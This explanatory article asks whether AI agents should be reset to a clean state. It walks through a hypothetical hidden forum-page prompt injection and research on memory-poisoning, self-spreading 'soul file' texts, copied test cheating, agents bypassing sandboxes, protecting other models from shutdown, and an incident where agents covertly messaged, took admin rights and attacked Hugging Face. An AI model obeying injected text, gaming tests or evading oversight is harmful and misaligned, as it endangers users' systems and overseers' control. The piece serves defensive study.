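# Resetting AI agents to a clean state or letting them keep what they have accumulated

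## What is an AI agent's state, and what does a reset delete?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so it can act over many steps instead of answering a single question. Companies use agents to write software, handle customer requests and process documents, and some of these jobs take days or weeks. An agent's state is the material it gathers during that time that shapes what it does next, including the conversation so far, notes, changed files and logins. A reset returns some or all of this material to a clean state, a starting point that the operators trust because they have either tested it or built it from trusted parts.

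A reset can remove instructions that an attacker planted and bad habits that the agent picked up in use, but it also deletes whatever the agent has worked out about the job. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, distinguishes episodic agents, which forget everything when a task ends, from always-on agents, which carry state into the next task, whether or not they run around the clock. Engineers more often call them stateless and stateful agents.

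### A model keeps nothing between calls

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and its context, which is the text it receives for that call. The model keeps nothing from a call after it ends. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation every time. A chatbot that seems to recall a name from ten minutes ago has received the name again. Anthropic's interface also accepts made-up replies from a developer in place of the model's earlier ones, and the model continues from them.

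Agents get their continuity the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a message with no tool request. Providers also offer to store the history on their own servers between requests (Anthropic's trial version deletes it within an hour of its last use), which reduces the data the developer has to send but stores nothing in the model itself.

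### A week on one repository

Suppose a company gives a coding agent access to the code repository for its payment service and a week to move the code to a new version of a library. On Monday the agent finds that the tests pass only when a local database is running, and writes this in its notes. On Tuesday it converts half the code. On Wednesday it hits an error, searches the web, and opens a forum page where somebody has posted a fix. Further down, the page has a line addressed to AI agents, in text too pale for people to notice, stating that projects using this library must also install a certain telemetry package.

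The agent installs the package from the command line, adds it to the build file that lists what the project needs, and notes that the build depends on it. On Thursday it tells a code-review agent that the package is required. Meanwhile, the package copies the repository's access key to a stranger's server. On Friday morning an engineer notices the traffic.

The pale line is a prompt injection, an instruction that is hidden in material an agent reads and that the agent then follows. The loop makes this possible because the harness appends the forum page to the same prompt that holds the engineer's request, so the model receives one long run of text. Labels mark where the parts came from, and Bolin gives their order of priority, with the system's and developer's messages above the user's, but a label only steers the model. Legitimate instructions have the same weakness. Anthropic warns users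 of Claude Code, its coding agent, that the model treats a project's instruction files as context, not as enforced configuration, and that anyone who needs to block an action whatever the model decides should use a separate mechanism. The attacker needs access only to a page that the agent might open, not to the company's systems.

### Four places where state lives

By Friday the injected instruction has left traces in several places, and each place needs a different reset.

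The harness, the user, the tools and the model all write to the **context**. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads its instruction files, the agent's saved notes and the names of its tools before the user types anything. The context is limited to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) on several current models, and it usually serves a single instance, or running copy, of the agent. It is also short-lived. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how agents store things outside the model, notes that partial plans and open hypotheses disappear when the context resets or the process stops, unless the system has saved them elsewhere. A person can read most of a context, but not all of it. Codex, for example, receives some of the model's reasoning in encrypted form, with only a summary in plain text.

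The matching reset is a new session, in which the harness drops the conversation and starts again from its standard opening. Dropping a conversation doesn't necessarily delete it. Anthropic notes that Claude Code users can clear a conversation and then resume it. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, but sets no such limit on conversations that a developer stores as long-running objects. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* says that transcripts from its hosted agents persist until the customer deletes them. These copies don't affect the new session unless someone loads them back in.

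**External memory** is the set of notes, databases or files that an agent writes in one session and reads in a later one. In Claude Code's simple version, the agent decides what seems worth saving, such as a user's correction or a deadline, and writes it to plain text files. At the start of every conversation, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index to those files, whichever is less, and the agent opens the other files when it needs them. All sessions working on the same repository on the same machine share the notes, which stay until a person or the agent edits or deletes them.

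Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stores that many agents can use at once, with a log of which agent and session each entry came from. Sharing makes the notes more useful, but it also means that one bad note can reach agents that never saw the forum page. Resetting this memory means deleting some or all of it. That is easy when the notes are files, but in the example the team loses Monday's discovery about the database.

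An agent's **surroundings** include everything else that it can change and may meet again, such as files, installed software, shared services, credentials and messages to other agents. Colleagues and other programs change these things too, and some last much longer than others. *Quine* (2026), a design that runs agents as ordinary operating-system processes, offers a way to sort them. A process loses its working memory when it ends, passes a few settings on to its successors, and leaves files that persist and that other processes can read by default. People can in principle read the files too, but hardly anyone inspects every package on a machine.

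An agent's memory is hard to separate from its surroundings. In *Memorix*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) count as memory the rule files in a repository, the drafts and tool outputs that the agent left behind, and outside documentation. Many of these are in the project folder, so deleting the agent's private notes would not remove them. They can also do damage without an attacker. When Zhang and colleagues gave agents documentation for the wrong version of the Torch library, the agents passed 37.8% of tasks, compared with 71.1% with no documentation.

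The matching reset is a rebuilt environment: a fresh machine or container (a sealed-off space for running software), a clean installation and a known copy of the files. Some services do part of this by default. Each session of Anthropic's hosted agents gets its own container and shares no files with other sessions, according to the third-party notes *Claude Managed Agents Environments*. In the payment service, if the agent has uploaded its work to the team's shared branch and the engineer rebuilds from Thursday's version, the build file will reinstall the telemetry package. The engineer can avoid this by rebuilding from Tuesday night's version, which does not contain the package.

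A rebuild also leaves systems the operators don't own unchanged. Ding and colleagues list payments, sent messages and records in outside systems among the things that often can't be literally undone. They found that only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed offer any way to roll back state.

Training sets a model's **weights**, and developers normally freeze them on release. They outlast every session, and all instances of a model share them, so the coding agent may well run on the same weights as a stranger's chatbot. A person can open the file but can't tell from its billions of numbers how the model will behave. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) describes the usual situation as θ<sub>t</sub> = θ<sub>0</sub>, meaning that the weights at any later time t equal the weights at the start. Each session therefore begins with the same model, however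 many notes have accumulated.

The matching reset restores a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from before the change. This does nothing for an ordinary agent, because its weights haven't changed. It matters only for agents whose model is still being trained during deployment, since that training could leave some trace of Wednesday's events in the weights.

How long an attack lasts depends largely on which of these places it reaches. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers partly by whether an attack plays out within one call, within one session or across sessions, with another class for attacks that sit in weights or training data or have no distinct payload. It counts an attack as cross-session only if the attack writes to the agent's memory. That is a little narrow for the example, since the altered build file would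 carry the package into next week even if the agent had never made a note of it.

### What each reset deletes on Friday

The table assumes that the engineer carries out one reset and leaves everything else alone. The rebuild uses Tuesday night's copy of the repository.

| Reset on Friday | Useful things it deletes | Harmful things it deletes |
|---|---|---|
| New session | The reasons behind Tuesday's choices, the dead ends already tried, the plan for the remaining code | The forum page, and the agent's later messages that treat the package as required |
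| Deletion of memory | The note about the local database and anything else learned about the project | The note that the build depends on the package |
| Rebuilt environment | Code written from Wednesday on, test data, harmless software the agent had set up | The installed package and its line in the build file |
| Restored checkpoint | Nothing if the weights are frozen; otherwise whatever skill the model gained from the week | Nothing if the weights are frozen; otherwise any habit it acquired from following the line |

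No single reset in the table is enough. If the team only starts a new session, the harness loads the notes, the agent reads that the build needs the telemetry package, and it carries on much as before. Xu and colleagues single out this kind of automatic writing to memory as a way for a temporary injection to reach later sessions. Even after all four resets, the stranger would still have the access key, which the team must cancel with the service that issued it, and the reviewing agent would still have Thursday's message in its own state.

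### Shutting down, compressing and rolling back

Three other operations can be mistaken for resets. Shutting an agent down stops the loop. The context is lost unless the harness has saved the conversation, but the notes, files and weights stay as they were. If the engineer stops the agent on Friday and restarts it on Monday, the telemetry package and the note about it are still there. A reset returns state to a trusted starting point and may need to interrupt the work only briefly.

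When a conversation outgrows the context window, the harness replaces the history with something shorter, which is called compaction. In Claude Code the replacement is a written summary, and Anthropic says the harness then rereads from disk up to five files that the agent has read or edited, starting with the most recently modified. Compaction is meant to keep what matters, and by Thursday the telemetry package looks like it matters. A summary could easily list the package as a project requirement and leave out the forum page, which would keep the instruction but lose the evidence of where it came from. OpenAI's version is even harder to check, because the compressed item is, in OpenAI's words, "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

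Rolling back to a recent save comes closest to a reset. Claude Code saves a checkpoint of the code before each user prompt and keeps the files for the 100 most recent checkpoints. The user can then restore the code, the conversation or both. Because rollback is meant to undo a mistake quickly, the obvious choice is a recent save, but one from Thursday morning already contains the injection. Going back to Wednesday morning would remove the forum page and the edit to the build file but leave the package installed. Anthropic notes that checkpoints do not track files changed by shell commands, or most edits from other sessions running at the same time.

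Rolling back can also make an agent duplicate actions it has already taken. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent that resumes from an earlier point and repeats its steps can word its requests slightly differently the second time. Outside services then treat them as new requests, and a payment can go out twice.

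## Why would resetting an agent make it safer?

The engineer who resets the payment agent expects the fresh copy to behave better than the one it replaces. Five things have to be true for that to work:

1. The starting state is good, so the agent behaves well when it begins.
2. Agents can go wrong after deployment.
3. The cause of the trouble lies in the state that the reset deletes.
4. The agent doesn't soon pick up the same trouble again.
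5. Something that the agent can't influence carries out the reset.

Few people doubt that an instruction an attacker plants on a forum page can make an agent that reads it go wrong. The same argument is harder to make when there is no attacker and the agent's behavior changes because of its own notes or the work of other agents.

### The agent has to start out well

Developers test a model before release, but they can't be certain that it behaves well. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, which the company was using heavily for its own work. After checking the training process, auditing the model and reviewing how staff used it, Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of six routes to serious harm, such as hiding weaknesses in code for later models to exploit. It did find that the model occasionally got past a technical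 obstacle by ignoring instructions. It also conceded that no assessment can cover every situation, so it may have missed bad behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances.

Others have less trust in the models they start from. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes models that do sloppy work and oversell it, though its author often gives them hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, which makes such faults more common and more visible. Training can also instil worse behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that models which learned to do this on coding tasks went on to misbehave more broadly, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* by Golechha, Black and Bloom.

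A reset can't remove aims that come from training, because they are in the weights, and even the checkpoint from release day has them. Anthropic found faults of this sort when it investigated several cybersecurity incidents. Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was operating on the real internet, and was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both faults in earlier models, which suggests that they came from training and that starting a fresh session would not have removed them.

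A reset still hinders a badly trained model. The model's aims return with every session, but the details of a plan, such as which steps are done and which server to use next, exist only in the context and notes that a reset clears. Anthropic relies partly on this. Mythos Preview would have to write down a complicated plan to pass it to many instances, or even to keep it through one session that outgrows the context window, and monitoring software or employees might read that text.

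Without shared memory, a hostile model would find it hard to attack just once. Suppose there are n good opportunities to do damage, and a separate instance meets each one and attacks with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is np(1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>, which is highest when p = 1/n, where it equals (1 − 1/n)<sup>n−1</sup>. With three opportunities that is 44%, and it falls towards 37% as n grows. So even with the best p, the model would usually attack either never or at least twice, and each extra attempt gives Anthropic's monitors another chance to catch it. If the instances shared lasting notes, one could record that it had attacked, so the others would know not to.

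Agents can cause some kinds of harm without memory. Anthropic describes a model that holds back safety research by doing poor work whenever it has an easy chance. Each instance could do that on its own, so daily resets would make no difference.

### New beliefs can change what an agent does with the same goals

Even an agent that starts out well could go wrong without any change to its goals, as Herd (2025) explains in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*. An agent pursues its goals based on its beliefs about the world. Most new beliefs, such as which folder the reports belong in, only make it better at its job, but a few change which actions its goals call for. Herd's human example is a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals.

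Herd gives the example of an AI agent that training has made helpful, harmless and honest towards people. The agent concludes that "people" includes some kinds of animals or AI systems, and saves that conclusion to memory. From then on it applies the same values to a different set of beings, although its weights haven't changed.

The agent in the payment service could also learn a harmful habit without any attacker. It might notice that reviewers approve its changes sooner when the summary leaves out the warnings, and save this as a tip. Its goal would still be to finish the move to the new library, but every later session would read the tip and hide problems from the reviewers. A search of the notes for an attacker's instructions would miss the tip.

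Herd's evidence is thin. It consists of anecdotes about ChatGPT conversations in which the model claims to be self-aware and to want to survive, possibly helped by ChatGPT's memory feature, and about long exchanges between models that end in radical statements. Herd admits to not having read these reports deeply or reproduced them. Herd is also unsure whether an agent would drift in a good or bad direction, since reflection might make its values more consistent either way. The account is still hard to dismiss because the risky kind of learning looks so much like the useful kind. Developers want agents to draw conclusions from experience, and it is hard to tell beforehand which conclusions will change how an agent interprets its goals.

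### Long-term aims can spread through shared memory

Herd mostly considers what happens inside one agent. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a May 2025 Redwood Research post by Alex Mallen, considers many instances that read and write the same memory. ("Memetic" refers to ideas that spread by copying.) An instance with a long-term aim has a reason to pass that aim on through the memory, because the instance will soon end and its successors could continue, whereas one that only wants to finish its task has no reason to leave anything beyond what helps the work. If long-term aims turn up even occasionally, the instances that have them will write more than their share of the notes meant to pass aims on.

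In Mallen's example, an AI dislikes something about how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but occasionally it writes a prominent note in a memory that people can't read, to make later instances care more. The concern becomes stronger and more common, until instances are willing to secretly tamper with future models' training data.

Mallen thinks tests before release could miss all of this. Testers can use invented entries to make a memory as large as the real one will be, but they can't reproduce the months of use that determine which entries survive. Mallen also called the risk speculative, with no clear example.

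### Is a model that came through training well likely to turn bad in use?

A commenter on the post thought it very unlikely that a model that came through training without ambitious bad aims would acquire them from text notes. Training selects among possible behaviours much more strongly than deployment does, and it involves an enormous number of attempts, so if such aims were easy to stumble upon, training should already have produced them.

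The commenter also argued that a memory goes through few rounds of selection if it spreads by helping with a six-month project or by escaping a review six months later. Notes that bring quick benefits should crowd out notes whose benefits take longer. And with the weights fixed, it is hard to find any text that turns a well-behaved model into a schemer. The commenter therefore expected sloppy work and cheating to spread in the near term, but not a drive for power. The commenter accepted that the argument is weaker if a developer works hard to prevent scheming during training but ignores it during deployment.

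Mallen replied that a model has more reason to care about the long term in deployment than in training. Almost nothing a model does in a training exercise affects the world after the exercise ends, whereas its work in deployment lasts. An instance making progress on a project knows that later instances will take it over, which gives it a reason to care what those instances want. Mallen expected the first ambitious aim to come from an unusually ambitious task or from reflection, and thought it could arise without selection. The commenter agreed that long-term thinking is more natural in deployment but still considered scheming notes unlikely as long as memories are text, and was less sure about less readable kinds of memory.

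Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which Mallen published in May 2026, extends the reply by suggesting that a model may leave training with a narrow wish to do whatever scores well, and that this wish may give way to more ambitious goals as the model accomplishes things in the world. This remains a conjecture. The experiments and incidents described below fit the commenter's forecast better, since what spread in them was cheating. The case for resets doesn't depend on who is right, because resetting an agent's memory deletes notes that encourage either cheating or ambition.

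Companies' published risk assessments mostly leave out the possibility that misalignment could spread during deployment, according to Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Mallen's 2026 follow-up. The companies rely heavily on tests from before release, as if a model's motives did not change afterward. Mallen found no discussion of spread during deployment in Google DeepMind's document for Gemini 3.1, xAI's for Grok 4.1, OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 or Meta's for Muse Spark, although Meta did give an overall assessment of the risk of losing control. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview does discuss it, but Mallen found no mention of it in the report's overall conclusions. Mallen's rough example of such spread is xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a period often called itself MechaHitler on X. Mallen interprets this as a chance trait that spread during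 deployment.

Anthropic argues that if information that makes models misbehave reached hundreds of instances over a few days, some employee would probably come across it. A first attempt to spread it might also fail and still alert the company. Mallen largely agrees that this protects against current models, which are not good at carrying out long plans unnoticed, but expects the protection to weaken as models improve. A record without incidents wouldn't prove that models are safe either, since a misaligned AI might wait for a good opportunity.

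### Where the cause sits

If agents misbehave because of their accumulated state, the same model should behave well without that state and badly with it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that test this with 20,111 agents, a total that counts an agent once for each round it worked.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer. Software flagged suspicious submissions, and language models then checked them without knowing which condition each agent had been in.

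Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid also put agents in teams with a shared file, which listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it was accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The weights were the same throughout, so the difference came from the text the agents read. Agents copied an accepted cheat nearly as often when the file showed it as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84) as when it showed it as a teammate's (84 of 84).

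Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Vaid also measured internal activity in a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale from 0, for an agent working alone, to 1, for an agent told outright that it could cheat. Agents that saw the accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw it without a label scored 0.35. Permission can't be the whole explanation, because most agents also copied a cheat that the file marked as rejected. A working cheat also shows an agent how to pass a test that every honest solution fails.

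Two of the experiments come close to testing a reset directly. In one, agents solved a problem and then, in the same conversation, a second problem with an empty team file. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In the other experiment, a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's written notes. The rates were then 39% and 32%, a difference small enough to be chance with 168 agents in each group. Ending the conversation removed most of the effect, even though the notes carried over.

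The result depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A reset is less necessary for such a model, at least for this kind of cheating. Vaid warns against ranking developers on this basis, because another team found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5.

An agent's accumulated state and its training can also contribute to the same bad behavior. In the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, the agents shared exploits on a message board. But according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, they probably would not have found the board unless they had already been looking for ways to cheat. Deleting what they had read there would have left that tendency in place.

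### The agent may pick up the trouble again

Vaid's fresh agents cheated at the baseline rate, but that rate was about a third. The likely reason is a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated even with an empty file. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 team agents cheated. A reset restores the standing instructions, so if they cause the cheating, each fresh agent still gets them in its first prompt.

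Agents can also pick up cheating from other agents. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. After four rounds, 30% of the agents on one problem were cheating. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An agent returned to such a network after a reset would still see code from the same neighbours. Cheating doesn't always spread, though, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

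Agents can also save and spread ways of cheating outside a designed experiment. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents writing mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. One agent found it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that the statement became trivially true, and it saved the trick to its own memory for future runs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques. Soon the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Clearing the first agent's memory would have achieved little by then, because it could have learned the trick again from the library.

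Marking the bad example as bad but leaving it in place is a weaker remedy. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats went on to cheat. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the shared file hadn't labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the file had marked it as accepted. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the file would stop the spread.

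If the team restarts the payment agent and it hits Wednesday's error again, it may well run the same search and open the same forum page. The reset gives the team time, but they still have to block the page or change what the agent may install.

### Something else has to carry out the reset

An agent can bypass a reset without meaning any harm if it can delay the reset or edit the copy that the reset restores. The payment agent might report that restarting now would lose important work, and an operator might believe it and postpone the restart. If the team keeps the agent's standing instructions in the repository the agent is editing, a restart could load whatever the agent last wrote there.

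The model forgets by default and the harness reloads its state, so the agent must not be able to change the harness. Mallen describes how that could fail if an instance starts an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company and uses it to alter other instances' memory files and instructions or to tamper with the servers that run the model. Mallen sees early signs that current models can start such copies and keep them running.

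Anthropic did not give Mythos Preview permission to manage access controls. It also ran its most autonomous agents either in sandboxes, which are closed-off environments, or with software that blocks risky actions. The company still thought the model could probably bypass at least one of these two barriers, because it had got past earlier versions while doing harmless work. Having another AI enforce these limits isn't clearly safer. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that researchers have found models acting to protect other models from shutdown.

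### Staying close to the agent that the testers examined

Even when nothing has gone wrong, resetting an agent brings it closer to the version that was tested for safety. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that when a government institute tests a model for dangerous capabilities, it examines a fixed version, which is meant to be the one the company releases. The results stay valid until the next update. That reasoning covers only the weights. An agent with a month of notes has the same weights as the one in the test, but it can behave very differently, as GPT-5.6 Luna did when the shared file contained a cheat.

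Vaid concludes that evaluators should let agents see the graded work of other agents, because tests of agents in isolation miss this. That would help, but testers still can't try every history an agent might build up, and the range of possible histories widens the longer it runs. Regular resets keep that range narrow. They also work when nobody has noticed a problem, which matters for faults like the tip about leaving out warnings, because that note doesn't look like an attack.

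How much the team gains from a reset depends on whether the testers examined the same clean state. Vaid's one sentence about acceptance changed how a model behaved, and a company's own instructions may run to hundreds of sentences that no outside tester has read. Anthropic believes the remaining risk of unnoticed bad behaviour in Mythos Preview comes from changes in how its staff use the model, such as heavy use of a new harness that brings out behaviour that never appeared in the tests. A team that wants to rely on test results therefore has to run the tests with its own instructions, tools and starting files, and run them again whenever any of these or the model's weights change.

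## What survives a reset?

When a session ends, the harness drops the context, along with any injected instruction that exists only there. But an agent that expects to lose its context saves notes first, and some attacks depend on that. Unwanted behaviour can also return when no trace of it seems to have survived. In July 2026 engineers at OpenAI replaced a service on which agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages, and within three days other agents were doing the same on the new one.

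### Files that the wipe leaves alone

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread because each agent that adopts one passes it on. To test whether such an idea could outlast resets, they built a simple world in which every agent works in short sessions. After each session, the harness wipes the agent's context but keeps its files. Each agent starts with an empty memory file and a "soul" file that describes its character and purpose. The agent can edit the soul file, which the harness pastes into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context. This layout comes from OpenClaw, a popular agent harness.

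The researchers planted an idea in one agent's soul file and paired that agent with fresh ones for a short exchange of messages. A language model then inspected the fresh agents' files. It counted an agent as infected only if the files contained the idea and would probably lead the agent to spread it in its next session. The researchers then paired the infected agents with more fresh ones and repeated the process along the chain. Because nobody can tell in advance which wording will spread, they had a language model rewrite the texts over many rounds and kept the most contagious.

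Some of the ideas involved an action, such as creating a file with a cryptocurrency advert or deleting the files in a user's home folder. Four of these spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but an attempt to make agents leak secrets failed on Haiku. The infection rate dipped at the second hop and then stayed roughly level, largely because the texts included instructions to copy them word for word.

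Where an agent stored the text strongly affected how often it spread. Of the infected agents, 88% wrote it into the soul file, and they infected the next agent in 55% of their meetings. The other 12% put it in another file and infected the next agent in 17%. Most failures in this second group happened because the carrier didn't pass the text on, not because its partner refused it. Without the text in its system prompt, the carrier often missed or dismissed the instruction to spread it. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that a file which the agent can rewrite and the harness always loads makes agents much easier to infect. Wiping the context does not clear such a file, and the harness loads it again afterwards. Claude Code's index of saved notes works in a similar way.

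The text that survives a reset may no longer resemble what the attacker planted. The researchers also spread opinions, such as a belief that AI systems should dominate people, and followed them for up to ten hops. In some chains the text kept spreading just as well but the opinion faded, because each agent reworded it and merged it with the helpful character already in its soul file. Some hops later, one doctrine of AI supremacy had been reduced to talk of keeping a protocol going and an offer to write monitoring scripts. A team searching its agents' files for the original message could easily have missed this version.

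Several of the evolved texts exploited the wipe by taking the form of a recovery guide for an agent that has just lost its memory, with advice to save the guide before the next wipe. A newly reset agent has little to check such a claim against. Agents with a blank soul file caught the ideas more often than agents with tasks to do, although the tasks helped mainly by distracting carriers from spreading the text. So a nearly empty clean state isn't the safest one. When the researchers added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the soul file, infection stopped almost completely, and the warning kept working even when they evolved new texts against it. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean its own file.

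Models differ widely in how easily they are infected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never spread any of the texts, and when the researchers planted one in its own soul file, it deleted the text and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted strongly unless its soul file was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model isn't reliably safer.

The threat was also smaller in more crowded settings. On a mock social network, where unrelated posts surrounded the planted one, the same method produced only one thing that spread, a hybrid that used an install script to overwrite the soul file directly. The researchers found no convincing outbreak on Moltbook, a real social network for agents. They call the risk real but limited for now, which seems fair, since every infection in the chain started with a text that somebody had bred for the purpose.

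### Memories that an agent looks up

A soul file is short enough to load every time. Larger memories don't fit into the context, so the harness either keeps only the most recent history or stores everything in a database and fetches the entries that most resemble the current task. One might expect either method to protect the agent a little, since a planted entry would soon be dropped or would rarely match the task.

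In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this with an attacker who could only publish web pages. The agent reads such a page during an ordinary task, and its memory system saves part of the text. In later sessions, on unrelated tasks, the saved text leads the agent to run the attacker's command or send out private data. The researchers used two commercial models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, and averaged three runs of each experiment.

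To test a memory that keeps recent history, researchers gave an agent three tasks that led it to a page containing injected text, then 20 unrelated tasks. Ordinary injections disappeared once newer material had filled the memory. The researchers' own injection remained in every round because it got the agent to renew it as it worked. Dropping the oldest material therefore can't replace a reset, because text that the agent keeps renewing never becomes old.

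The database experiment began with 3,000 entries and 300 tasks that led the agent to the page. By the end, the memory held about 240 copies of the planted text, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the harness fetched 50 entries for an unrelated task, about 23 were malicious, so less than a tenth of the database supplied nearly half of what the agent read from it. These figures reflect very heavy exposure, though. Yang and colleagues explain the danger with an agent that picks up the text on one unlucky visit, and the experiment doesn't show how effective a single copy would be.

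How the memory system wrote its entries affected the attack success rate more than how it looked them up. When it saved the raw history, the rate was about 77%. When the agent first condensed each session into a reflection, the rate fell to about 12%, and for memories that kept only refined lessons it was between 3% and 15%. Condensing removed most of the planted text as noise, but sometimes it turned the attacker's command into a concise rule. Yang and colleagues reject condensing as a defence, and the risk over repeated rounds supports their view. If the attack works in 15% of rounds and the rounds are independent, the chance that it works at least once in 20 rounds is 1 − 0.85<sup>20</sup>, or about 96%. Even at 3%, the chance is 46%.

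The success rate also stayed above 60% with each of three standard prompt wordings meant to make the model distrust outside text. These wordings make the model careful with web pages, but an entry from memory looks like something the agent worked out itself.

The attack in *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) relies entirely on an agent's trust in its own saved experience. It plants only false experience, with no instructions to the agent. Srivastava and He tested it on Data Interpreter, an agent in the software-writing framework MetaGPT, running on GPT-4o. After a task that it judges successful, this agent saves the request and the steps it took. When a similar request arrives, it searches for past successes by wording and meaning, and imitates them.

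The attacker supplies a harmless-looking document, such as the introductory file of a code project. As the agent works through the document, it saves both ordinary and bad records to its memory, all labelled as proven practice. The bad records contain advice such as skipping validation, forcing code past the usual checks or uploading results to an outside address. Srivastava and He found that a small number of these records made up a large share of what the agent retrieved on ordinary tasks. Because the memory is stored in a shared location, other users' sessions read it too, and the effect lasts until somebody purges the memory.

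The attack works only on a careless system, one in which the agent runs code it finds in documentation and the memory doesn't record where entries came from. A search for suspicious instructions then finds nothing, as with the payment agent's tip about leaving out warnings, because the planted records have the same form as the genuine ones. Only a reader who knows that skipping validation is a bad idea can tell them apart.

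### A message board that came back

The agents in OpenAI's July incident started about as clean as a reset could make them. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test that gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to build an attack that uses the flaw to retrieve a secret string, the flag. Each agent began with an empty context in its own container, and OpenAI meant to keep it apart from the internet and from every other agent. But all the containers fetched software packages from one internal service, and agents found that they could leave messages for each other there.

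OpenAI investigated what followed in a technical report, and METR did so in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models independently of the companies that build them. Two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they received about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR warns that the model made mistakes the staff may not have caught.

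According to OpenAI, agents began leaving each other notes in May, during training. An agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking any other agent to upload it, and agents that found such notes began to leave their own. By 4 July agents were using the service so heavily that it broke down. Responders discovered that agents had also gained administrator rights over it. The responders took the service offline and, early on 6 July, switched to a newly built copy with empty storage, which OpenAI says erased every message. They also fixed the weakness that had given agents those rights.

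The first message on the new service was posted on the afternoon of 8 July, 63 hours after the switch and about 19 hours after the earliest new test runs in METR's collection began. Late that evening another agent, which had concluded that its task was impossible, set up a second board to ask for ideas. It was unaware of the exchange already under way, and its board became the main one. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

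By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of this traffic was about ways to pass without solving the task as intended. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they wanted to know how it worked and thought Hugging Face might hold clues. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, and they got into parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and the next day connected it with the break-in.

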